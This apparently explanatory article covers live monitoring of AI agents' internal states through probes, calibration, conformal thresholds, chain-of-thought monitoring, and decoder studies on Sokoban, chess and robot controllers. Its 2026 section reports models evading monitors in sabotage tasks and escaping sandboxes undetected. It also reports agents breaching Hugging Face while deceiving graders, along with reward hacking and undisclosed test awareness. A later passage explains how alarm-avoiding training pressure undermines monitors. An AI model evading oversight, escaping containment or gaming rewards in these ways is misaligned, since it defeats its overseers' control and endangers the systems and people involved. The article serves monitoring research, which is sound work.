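# Reading an AI agent's intentions live during high-stakes deployment

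## What a live readout is and why people want one

A live readout reports on the internal state of an AI agent while it works, so that a person or a program can predict what it will do next. An AI agent is software that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or moving a robot's arm. Most agents run on neural networks, which turn inputs into outputs through a long series of arithmetic steps. Engineers can record some of the intermediate results and use them to predict the agent's behaviour before it acts. If the prediction is accurate and comes early enough, software can hold back a harmful action or ask someone to review it.

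Live readouts draw on interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, and on the much older practice of monitoring computer systems for faults and intrusions.

### From the agent's input to the alarm

Suppose a hospital asks an agent to remove duplicate entries from its patient database. The agent is a language model (a network that writes text piece by piece) with access to a tool that runs database commands. It has found several thousand pairs of matching records and is about to write a deletion command. The right command removes one record from each pair, but a shorter one removes both, which would erase thousands of patients from the database. A quick check for duplicates afterwards would pass in either case.

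The chain begins with the agent's input, which consists of the hospital's instruction, the list of tables and the results of earlier commands. The network cuts this text into small pieces and computes a list of numbers for each piece at each layer. The list for one piece at one layer is called an *activation*. In a large model it can have thousands of entries. A toy activation with three entries might be (0.5, −1.0, 2.0).

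A *decoder* is any tool that turns activations into a prediction or description that a person or program can use. The simplest kind is a *probe*, a small classifier that maps an activation to a score for one property. To build one for the hospital, engineers would collect activations from past runs, label each by whether the agent went on to delete records it should have kept, and fit one weight for each entry in the activation. The probe multiplies each entry by its weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1, usually with the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)). With weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 1.2 and a constant of −1.0, the toy activation gives a total of 0.5 − 0.5 + 2.4 − 1.0 = 1.4, which the function converts to a score of about 0.80.

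That score is the *readout* at this moment of the run. It expresses a *predicted intention*, which here means a forecast of the agent's later behaviour made from its internal state. In this case, the forecast is a score of 0.80 for "will delete records it should keep". The term doesn't imply conscious purpose. The labels in this example record only what the agent did, so a high score could precede either a mistake or a deliberate shortcut.

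An *alarm policy* is the rule that combines readouts, compares the result with a threshold and triggers a response. The hospital's policy might average the last five readouts and, if the average is above 0.70, hold any deletion command until an administrator has looked at it. Engineers call this *inline* monitoring because it can delay the agent until a reading is done. *Asynchronous* monitoring runs alongside the agent without delaying it, so it could raise the alarm after the records have been deleted.

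Working systems can have more links than this. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the chain the company uses to monitor its own internal agents. It starts with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and then a response by people. In a *cascade*, a monitor that uses little compute checks everything and passes only the suspicious cases to one that uses more.

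### Measuring a decoder

To test its probe, the hospital could replay 1,000 harmless commands and 50 harmful ones from test runs. Suppose the alarm goes off for 45 of the harmful commands and 20 of the harmless ones. The *detection rate*, the share of harmful cases that trigger an alarm, is then 90%, and the *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless cases that do so, is 2%. Both rates depend on the threshold, and raising it either lowers them or leaves them unchanged.

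Researchers often want a figure that does not depend on the threshold, and they usually choose *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. If two harmful commands score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the harmful command scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a change to the agent halved every score, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but an alarm set at 0.70 would never go off.

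*Calibration*, which AUROC does not measure, is how closely the rates implied by a score or threshold match the actual rates. If a probe gives 100 commands a probability of harm near 0.80, about 80 of them should turn out to be harmful. If only 30 do, the probe is badly calibrated, however well it ranks them. A threshold is also badly calibrated if it was set to produce 2% false alarms and now produces 6%.

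*Conformal prediction* is a way to set a threshold so that its error rate has a known bound. The hospital takes 99 harmless runs that weren't used to train the probe, records the highest score in each, sorts these scores in ascending order, and sets the threshold at the 95th. If a new harmless run resembles the old ones, its highest score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the combined order. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. The method is attractive because this bound holds however the scores are distributed, provided the new run resembles the old ones. But the bound doesn't show that the probe can detect harmful runs. A probe that produced random numbers would also satisfy it, and would miss about 95% of the harmful runs.

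### Outputs, written reasoning and activations

A monitor can work without reading activations. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes it as common practice to have one language model review another's actions, chain of thought, or both. The *chain of thought* is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts.

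In the hospital example, an output monitor checks the actual command that does the damage. But that command is complete only just before it runs, and a reviewer must know the database to see what is wrong with it. The chain of thought may reveal the problem much earlier, perhaps in a remark that deleting both copies would also satisfy the check, which anyone can read. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper that built a broad set of tests for this kind of monitoring, found that its chain-of-thought monitors outperformed monitors of actions alone in practical settings, and that longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor.

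A model can also settle on the shorter command without writing anything about it. The activations exist in either case, because the network cannot produce a word without computing them. There is some direct evidence that they hold information the text leaves out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 treated a situation as a test without saying so. The researchers, at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found these cases with a decoder that describes activations in words and backed them up with independent methods. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model collects credit for a task by a route its designers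 did not intend. Goodfire built probes on that signal to detect reward hacking in real time. The hospital agent's shorter command would be a small case of reward hacking.

Activations are lists of numbers that people can't interpret without a decoder, and the decoder can be wrong. Running a decoder also requires access to the network's internals, so a hospital that rents its agent over the internet will usually have to rely on the provider for this. Researchers call this kind of inspection *white-box* monitoring, and they call reading outputs and written reasoning *black-box* monitoring.

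### Why interest rose in 2026

For a while, reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out, looked like the better option. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which recommended investing in this approach alongside existing safety methods. They also warned that the opportunity to monitor models this way might be fragile.

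AISI, a research organisation inside the British government, has since tracked how far that warning has come true. Its *Technical primer* (December 2026) defines *monitorability* as how far observers can work out, from a system's actions, outputs and any other available evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as it should. AISI says good monitoring catches mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies, and triggers automated safeguards or human review. It considers monitoring more important when an agent has more access and the stakes are higher, as in critical national infrastructure and financial services. It adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

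The accompanying research report is less reassuring. From tests of advanced models before their release, Taylor and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to a Chinese news report on these results, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Earlier models had managed at most about 6 minutes' worth. An independent estimate on a wider set of tasks, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, put the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wide margin because Astra solved nearly everything in the set. Working from data up to April 2026, the same testers had not expected models to reach 30 minutes before the end of the decade. Choosing between two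 deletion commands is a far smaller problem than these, so a model this strong could plausibly do it without writing anything down.

AISI also had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. 凤凰网科技 notes that this figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and that the institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

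OpenAI had reported a similar decline in September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. It could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. These findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. Overall, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages inside innocent-looking reasoning, but still concluded that auditing needs techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

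Part of the worry is about Astra's design. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth" in part of the network, a method that saves computing power but leaves some reasoning steps unexpressed. OpenAI attributes little or none of the drop in monitorability to recurrent depth.

Interpretability researchers have changed their plans in response. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly at fully understanding how networks work, and now favours research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One of its main projects is monitoring misalignment that a model does not put into words. Lindsey presents the loss of black-box monitorability as a growing concern, citing OpenAI's report on Astra and the finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier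 Claude models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar practical turn that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier. These developments are a reason to test whether activation monitors work well, but they don't prove that they do.

Incidents made the need for live readouts more urgent. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal test of hacking ability escaped their sandbox and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for solutions to the test. In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that its current chain-of-thought monitoring system was not running at the time because earlier efforts had focused on internal coding work. The company states that the system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The models wrote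 quite openly about trying to deceive the automated graders, and text monitors work best in cases like this.

Agents in one of AISI's own cyber evaluations took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests and added real-time monitoring, among other changes, before resuming them (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

### What decides whether a readout helps

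A decoder that does well in a laboratory may still fail to protect the hospital's records because of four problems: time, calibration, operators and adversarial pressure.

A database can carry out a deletion in under a second. If the score rises while the agent is still comparing records, an administrator has a chance to step in. If it rises only with the last word of the command, software can still hold the command, but a person watching a screen would be too late.

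Calibration is a problem because every threshold is set using old runs. If the hospital installs a newer version of the agent, or sets it to work on billing records, harmless commands may start to score 0.75. It would be worse if harmful commands started to score 0.60, because no alarm would reveal the change.

A live readout's usefulness also depends on how operators respond to it. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, 10,000 harmless commands a day produce 200 false alarms, and an administrator who has dismissed 199 of them may well dismiss the next one unread. A quiet display encourages *over-trust*, which means relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants. Even when an alarm points to something real, operators may not stop the agent. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, a security tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its internal network. Responders traced the activity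 to the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The decoder comes under adversarial pressure once something depends on its output. An agent that can tell which commands get held has a reason to look for ones that don't. Training can have the same effect even if the agent plans nothing. If engineers reward the hospital's agent for finishing its work without alarms, they reward undetected harmful commands as well as harmless ones.

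## Reading plans from game-playing agents

Games make it easy to check whether a decoder can forecast an agent's behaviour. The computer records every move, so researchers can compare each forecast with what the agent did next, and they can replay a position with one detail changed. Several of these studies use Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, which can make the level unsolvable. Playing well therefore takes planning, which a decoder can try to detect.

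### Forecasting from a plan or from a simulation

*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compared three kinds of Sokoban agent. All of them learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a numerical reward.

*Explicitly planning* agents contain a *world model*, a learned simulator of the game, and try out moves in it before making one. The study used two: MuZero, whose designers wrote its search procedure by hand, and Thinker, which learns how to use its simulator. *Implicitly planning* agents, represented in the study by DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), have no simulator or search procedure but behave as though they plan, for instance by solving more levels when they have more time to compute. *Non-planning* agents, represented by IMPALA, have no simulator or search procedure, don't behave as though they plan, and typically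 do badly at puzzles like Sokoban.

For each agent, the researchers trained a separate network, the predictor, on up to 50,000 recorded moves. Its main task was to predict the agent's next five moves, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. For a second task, the researchers painted one random floor square blue, which had no effect on the game, and had the predictor forecast whether the agent would stand on it within five moves.

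Given only the board and the agent's current move, the predictor got all five of MuZero's next moves right 40% of the time. When it also received MuZero's plan, meaning the sequence of simulated moves that the search had visited most, accuracy rose to 87%. If errors were independent across moves, these figures would correspond to about 83% and 97% per move. Thinker's plans helped about as much. DRC and IMPALA have no plan that can be copied out, so the researchers gave the predictor the agents' activations instead. The activations moderately improved the move forecasts but did not improve the blue-square forecasts.

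The moderate gain is hard to interpret. IMPALA's activations also helped, although IMPALA isn't supposed to plan, so the activations may just have described the board in a form that was easier to learn from. The failure on the blue square is more instructive. Chung and colleagues suggest that the agents may have left the square out of their internal representation because it never affected the reward. Safety monitors often have to watch for things that don't affect the reward. If the hospital agent's reward depends only on passing the duplicates check, training does little to make its network represent which patients disappear.

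The researchers also tried forecasting by simulation. They ran DRC or IMPALA for five moves inside a learned world model and gave the predictor the result. These forecasts beat even those based on MuZero's and Thinker's plans, because the world model was so accurate that the simulated agent behaved almost exactly like the real one.

They then degraded the world model in three separate tests by making it much smaller, replacing a quarter of the agent's moves with no move, or showing the player up to one square from its true position. Accuracy on the five-move task generally fell less for the plans of MuZero and Thinker than for the simulations of DRC and IMPALA. One likely reason is that a search can find sensible moves even when it predicts the future board incorrectly, while an agent in a faulty simulation encounters boards unlike any in its training and may act differently than it would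 in the real game. On the blue-square task, neither method was consistently better. This part of the study used only one trained agent of each type, so the evidence is fairly limited.

Few real settings have a near-perfect simulator. A simulator for a self-driving car, for example, would have to predict camera images. In such settings, reading the agent's plan directly looks more attractive, if somebody can find it.

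### Finding a plan that nobody built in

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) guessed what form a plan might take inside DRC, tested the guess, and found a plan, although DRC's designers gave it no component for holding one.

DRC's activations form a grid that lines up with the board, with 32 numbers for each square at each of three layers. The network runs through its layers three times before every move, and each pass is called a *tick*. The researchers guessed that DRC would store its plan square by square. They defined two properties of each square, the direction in which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each property can be up, down, left, right or "never again in this game".

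To decode these values, they trained a small linear probe for each property at each layer. Each probe takes only one square's 32 numbers as input and has five possible outputs, so it has 160 weights. The labels came from the rest of each recorded game. A training set of 3,000 games supplied about 106,600 positions of 64 squares each, or about 6.8 million labelled squares.

Most squares never have a box pushed off them, so a probe that always predicted "never" would have high accuracy. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which is high for a direction such as "up" only if most of the probe's "up" predictions are correct and it finds most of the real "up" cases. At the middle layer, the box-push probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions, and the probe for the agent's own steps scored 0.82 to 0.83. A probe given only the visible contents of the square scored zero for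 three directions and at most 0.31 for the fourth. This is a weak baseline because one square contains very little information about the board. When both probes were given a 3×3 patch, the box-push scores were about 0.93 for the probe using activations and 0.40 to 0.42 for the one using the visible board.

The decoded directions, drawn on the board as arrows, usually join up into routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues could watch these routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. When the researchers held the agent still for its first five turns, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the probes' forecasts of its later behaviour became steadily more accurate.

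The researchers also tried, without success, to train probes to predict which way the agent would move in *n* turns, for every *n* from 1 to 10. These had 64 times as many weights but did only slightly better than probes that saw the raw board. The activations show where each box will go but not, in any simple form, which box the agent will move first. This may be part of the reason why DRC's activations helped Chung and colleagues so little, since their predictor had to predict the moves in order. Their DRC agent had also had only a tenth of the training.

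This shows only that the plan is readable. To test whether it guides the agent, the researchers used the probes' weights to edit the activations. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk either a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added the probe's "never" pattern to the squares of the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route.

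At the last layer, this made the agent solve the level by the long path in 98.8% of cases, compared with 28% for random patterns of similar size. For box routes, the figures were 80.6% and 4%. The effect on box routes was much weaker at the first layer, where the figures were 56% and 32%. This suggests that the decoded routes influence what the agent does, though the strength of the evidence depends on the layer.

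### A blocked route, as a live viewer would see it

Bush and colleagues also added walls in the middle of a game to see whether the decoded plan would change. The example below is invented but follows the same pattern. The agent (a) stands above a box (b), and the target (t) is three squares below the box.

```
    A B C D E
1   . . a . .
2   . . b . .
3   . . . . .
4   . . . . .
5   . . t . .
```

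After the agent's first push, a wall appears on C4.

| Moment | Decoded box route | What a viewer would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first move | C2 down, C3 down, C4 down | The box will reach the target in three pushes |
| Box on C3, wall just added on C4 | C3 down, C4 down | Two more pushes, which is no longer possible |
| A few ticks later | C3 down is fading, C3 right is appearing | The agent is changing its route, and no forecast is safe yet |
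| After the revision | C3 right, D3 down, D4 down, D5 left | The box will go round the wall in four pushes |

The new route takes ten moves instead of two because the agent has to walk round the box each time it changes direction. The first readout was correct when it appeared. The second still accurately described the plan in the activations, but it was already wrong about what would happen.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the arithmetic behind such a revision in another DRC agent. They found that individual activations on each square correspond to directions, so anyone can read the plan without training a probe. A high value in a "down" channel on C3 means a box on C3 will move down. The network's weights extend a route one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights carry back along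 the route, erasing its last few steps. Where two directions are active on one square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. In the example, the wall's negative value would spread from C4 to C3 and weaken "down" until "right" replaced it.

In two of the five examples that Bush and colleagues show, the agent kept to its planned route even after a wall disappeared and opened a shorter one. Someone watching only the board would have expected it to take the shortcut, so the decoder would have given the better forecast.

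### Look-ahead in a chess network

Unlike the small Sokoban networks that researchers train for experiments, Leela Chess Zero is a leading chess engine. It normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, but the network plays strongly even without the search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone to find out whether it considers future moves or only recognises promising patterns on the current board.

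Researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that have a single winning move, that the chess network Leela solves, and that a weaker version of it fails. They then used a simple probe to decode from Leela the destination square of the player's next move after the opponent's reply. The probe was 92% accurate. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe was not working out the answer by itself.

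To test for causation, the researchers used *activation patching*. They ran the network on a slightly altered board, copied the activations for a single square, and inserted them into a run on the original board. If the output changes a lot, the original activations on that square held information the network needed. On average, patching the destination of the follow-up move at layer 10 reduced the odds of the correct first move by as much as a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential unrelated square had less than a third of that effect, measured in log odds. A single number controls how much information passes from the destination of the follow-up move to the destination of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that number to zero had an effect as large as a fall from 50% to 18%.

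*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to longer lines. The probes' accuracy fell with distance and was low by the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though they could still find some information about it. How much a future move mattered depended heavily on the type of position. Cruz also found evidence that the network considers more than one line, since damaging the activations for one line often made it choose the other. A monitor that displays only the most likely plan would hide the alternatives.

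### A readable signal may not control the outcome

Probes in Cruz's study could decode the opponent's replies, but it isn't clear that Leela uses this information. Patching the squares involved had no significant direct effect on Leela's choice, though patching one square at a time can miss an effect that is spread over many parts of the network.

Taufeeque and colleagues found a clearer case in Sokoban. They measured how often editing a signal made the agent take a different action that they had chosen. For signals about the agent's own movement, edits based on a probe succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 53% for edits to channels they had identified by hand. For box movement, the figures were 83% and 86%. They attribute the gap to the probes giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, as well as to those that carry it. These percentages aren't comparable with the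 98.8% above, which came from specially built levels and edits repeated throughout the game.

The same thing could easily happen in the hospital. If most of the harmful deletions in the training data involved very large tables, a probe might learn to respond to table size. It would predict well until the agent began running correct commands on large tables.

A probe that only predicts behaviour can be useful while conditions stay the same, just as a barometer is useful without causing storms. But an operator usually wants to rely on the probe after the tasks have changed, and a signal that helps produce the behaviour is more likely to keep predicting it than one that happens to accompany it. Testing by intervention whether the signal affects behaviour matters even more if the operator plans to correct the agent by editing its activations, since editing a mere correlate may do nothing.

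Other parts of the network can override even a causal signal. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked for chess puzzles in which Leela's middle layers favour the winning move but its final output does not. To find them, they switched off the contributions of the later layers and converted what remained into a choice of move. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. Nearly the same selection rules gave 23,601 puzzles that the network solves, so forgetting is not rare in positions of this kind.

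The network still looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles. Probes decoded the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and blocking the flow of information from that move still lowered the probability of the winning move. But the late layers shift towards safer play, and the winning move is usually a sacrifice. When the researchers edited the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had forgotten. Treating the decoded winning line as a forecast would have given the wrong move in all 8,648 positions. Intervening on a signal can show that it affects the output, but finding out how often the agent follows it requires comparing it with the agent's final behaviour.

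### Forecasts that expire

A forecast can also go out of date when nothing on the board changes. Bush and colleagues built levels in which a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. In five examples with corridors 14 squares long, the plan decoded after the first three ticks was to make this mistake, and an agent that had to move at that point did make it. With five extra turns to compute, the same agent extended its route back from the far end of the corridor, dropped the bad push and solved the level.

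The early readout therefore correctly predicted what the agent would do if it had to move immediately, but not what it would do if it could wait. This makes a monitor harder to score. If the labels record only the agent's final action, the early readout counts as a false alarm, even though it described the plan correctly at the time. A monitor could also change the behaviour it is forecasting. If it holds back an action while a network like DRC keeps computing, the network may choose a different one.

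MuZero's forecasts can also become outdated, because it searches again before every move and may change its plan. The 87% accuracy already accounts for any such changes within five moves, but it doesn't cover later moves. Chung and colleagues warn that a mistaken forecast of an unsafe action could lead someone to shut down an agent that was never going to take it. An alarm based on a plan should at least check that the agent still has that plan before anyone acts on the alarm.

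### What open-ended tasks lack

Plans are easier to decode in Sokoban and chess than in most work. The whole board is visible, and in the standard versions of these experiments the Sokoban agents always took their top-rated action in a game without chance. A complete reading of the agent and the board would be enough to predict everything that followed. A hospital agent receives new information as it works, such as an error message or a reply from a colleague, and no reading of its current activations can reveal how it will respond to information that doesn't exist yet. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same internal state can lead to different actions.

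Researchers also knew what to look for and roughly where. Both the Sokoban and the chess networks keep separate activations for each square of the board, and a plan in either game consists of moves between squares. Even so, the guess that DRC stores its future actions in order was wrong. Nobody has a comparable list of everything an agent might do with a database, and the agent's activations aren't arranged like a map of the hospital.

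Some of the best figures depend on which positions the researchers chose. To show that look-ahead exists, Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that have one best line and that the network solves. A live monitor can't filter cases this way, because nobody knows beforehand which ones the agent will get right. Jenner and colleagues also caution that their results allow no immediate conclusions about language models. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second type of network and preliminary signs in an agent playing a version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unclear whether ordinary agents learn to plan in ordinary environments.

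Finally, games supply almost unlimited labels. The Sokoban probes learned from millions of squares that the computer labelled using the rest of the game. The hospital had 50 harmful commands, all from test runs, and someone who knows the database would have had to label each one as harmful.

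## Reading robot controllers while they move

A decoder has less information to use with a robot arm than with a Sokoban agent. There is no board of squares on which to look for a plan, the robot's cameras show only part of the scene, and a cup can slip for reasons that do not show up in its activations. Researchers have still tested decoders on physical robots as well as in simulation. Most of these decoders predict whether the robot will fail at its task, and far fewer show what it is about to do.

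### From a camera image to a batch of movements

Much of this work concerns *vision-language-action models*, networks that map camera images and an instruction, such as "put the lid on the pot", to robot movements. The network divides each image into patches and the instruction into pieces of words. At each layer, it computes an activation, which is a list of numbers, for every patch and piece. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) took activations of 4,096 numbers each from 33 layers of OpenVLA, an open-source model used in many of these studies.

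The last layer feeds the part of the network that produces movements. OpenVLA and π0-FAST generate movements as a series of codes, much as a language model generates words, and then convert the codes into commands for the arm. A related model, π0, starts from random numbers and refines them into a movement over several passes.

The controller usually outputs a *chunk*, a batch of movements for the next few time steps. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, takes new images and computes another. OpenVLA produces only one step at a time, but in *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) ran a later version of it in chunks of 8 steps and another model, π0.5, in chunks of 10.

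A decoder can read the activations as soon as the network has computed a chunk of actions, before the arm starts to move, so software could cancel the whole chunk. But the network computes nothing new until the next chunk, so if the lid slips just after a chunk begins, the activations can't reflect it until the robot looks again.

Which activations the decoder reads also matters. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, point out that activations at the image patches represent the scene, those at the words represent the instruction, and those at a further set of positions represent the coming movement. A decoder that averages over all these positions mixes the three kinds of information.

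### A failure detector, step by step

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure detector meant to work on tasks it has never seen. After each chunk, the detector collects the activations from the network's final layer and combines them into one list of numbers, for instance by averaging. A small network turns this list into a number between 0 and 1, which is added to a running total that serves as the failure score. A second version replaces the running total with a network that has a memory and outputs a score between 0 and 1 directly.

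To train the detector, the researchers labelled each run only as a success or a failure. Training raises the detector's score at every step of a failed run and lowers it at every step of a successful one. This saves a lot of work because nobody has to mark when a run went wrong, but the first seconds of a failed run count as failure even if the arm was still doing everything right.

The running total grows even in successful runs, so the threshold has to grow with it. Gu and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction. At each time step, they take the average score of successful runs and add a margin, sized to keep the false-alarm rate on similar runs at or below a level the operator chooses.

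An invented run with the lid and the pot shows how this works:

| Reading | What the arm is doing | New output | Running total | Threshold | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reaching for the lid | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | No |
| 2 | Closing the gripper | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | No |
| 3 | Lifting, as the lid slips | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | No |
| 4 | Moving to the pot with an empty gripper | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 | Yes |

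A fixed threshold of 0.5 would have raised the alarm one reading earlier, but it would also have stopped every successful run whose total passed 0.5 before the lid was on the pot.

Gu and colleagues tested the detector in simulation on OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST. They also ran π0-FAST on a physical Franka arm, with 13 tasks such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth, and collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each. In every test they kept some tasks out of training. On these unseen tasks, the better version of the detector averaged an AUROC of 0.78 in simulation, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. On the physical arm, it reached 0.87 on familiar tasks but only 0.64 on unseen ones, which is not far above guessing. The researchers suspect that failures on the real tasks were more varied. The detector adds less than a millisecond to each reading.

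To measure how early the detector gave warning, the researchers had people watch recordings of failed runs and mark when they would have taken over. In simulation, the detector often raised the alarm before that point. For π0-FAST, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first time step. In the examples the researchers describe from the physical arm, the alarm came only after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper.

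An alarm at the first time step can't be a response to a slip, because the arm has barely moved. It probably reflects the starting position or the difficulty of the task. In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) estimated how well the task alone predicts failure, using simulated runs that Gu and colleagues had released. A predictor that knew only which task the robot was attempting, and how often other attempts at it had failed, reached an AUROC of 0.84. Li and colleagues didn't rerun the trained detectors, so this doesn't prove that the detectors rely on the same information. But a warning that reflects only the task's difficulty is useful mainly before the robot starts, and it doesn't require a live readout.

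The false-alarm rate was also less dependable on new tasks. Gu and colleagues found that it exceeded the chosen level on three of their benchmarks. In simulated tests by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, a detector of the same kind had a false-alarm rate of 26.5% when set for 5%.

### Watching the movements or the scene

A monitor can also look for failures without reading the layers that compute the controller's movements. Sentinel, from *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), does this by combining two checks.

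One of Sentinel's checks compares successive plans. Suppose a controller plans steps 1 to 8, carries out the first four and then plans steps 5 to 12. If, in the steps both plans cover, the old plan passes an obstacle on the left and the new one passes it on the right, the controller may be switching back and forth. These controllers choose partly at random, so two single plans could differ for harmless reasons. Sentinel therefore draws many plans each time, measures how much each group differs from the previous one over the steps they share, and adds up the differences over the run. It raises the alarm when the total exceeds the 95th percentile of totals from successful runs.

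This check can't catch a robot that steadily carries out a bad plan, such as putting an object in the wrong place. For such cases, Sentinel also sends video of the run, a description of the task and its time limit to a general-purpose model that can interpret images, and asks it whether the robot is making progress. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer. Agia and colleagues consider this acceptable because a robot that is merely stuck seldom needs to be stopped immediately.

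In simulated tests made up mostly of steady failures, comparing plans caught 44% of the failures, and the two checks together caught 93%. On a physical robot pushing a chair, with ten successful and ten failed runs, comparing plans caught eight failures and GPT-4o caught nine. Together they caught all ten, with one false alarm. Agia and colleagues claim only that Sentinel detects failures as they happen, not that it predicts them.

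The method of comparing a controller's overlapping plans was tested on controllers smaller than vision-language-action models, and it doesn't carry over easily to these larger models. OpenVLA plans one step at a time, so it has no overlapping plans to compare. When Gu and colleagues tried the method on unseen simulated tasks, it reached an AUROC of 0.85 on π0-FAST, slightly better than their own detector, but 0.48 on π0. Drawing ten plans instead of one also made π0-FAST more than twice as slow.

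Examples of failure are hard to collect and never cover everything that can go wrong, so Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained their detector, FAIL-Detect, only on successful runs. Its most reliable version uses the controller's inputs, which are features of the camera images and the robot's own position. A network learns to convert familiar inputs into numbers that follow a bell curve around zero. Unfamiliar inputs tend to land further out, so the squared distance from zero is the score. The threshold varies over the task, as in the detector by Gu and colleagues.

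Xu and colleagues tried several such scores. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs that pass without an alarm. Guessing gives 50%. The best scores averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on a physical two-armed robot that folded towels and wiped up spills. These figures slightly overstate the accuracy an operator could expect, since an operator has to pick a score before knowing which will do best.

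The weakness of this approach is that it can flag a successful run just because the situation is unfamiliar. The researchers gave the physical robot a green towel when it had trained only with white and grey ones, and in another test they crumpled the towel and put a spatula beside it. With thresholds set in familiar settings, some of the scores flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. Setting new thresholds from successful runs in the changed settings helped, but it requires collecting those runs first. Xu and colleagues add that many of the successful runs in changed settings were slow or jerky, so some of the false alarms may have picked up real problems.

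More recent work suggests that no single signal detects every kind of failure. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combined two signals that need little computation and tested them in simulation and on real-world tasks. Only the combination was reliable across tasks. One signal did well when the robot made rapid, jerky movements in unfamiliar situations, while the other caught more cases where it repeated a failed action endlessly or defaulted to a movement that didn't fit the scene.

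### What a clock can achieve

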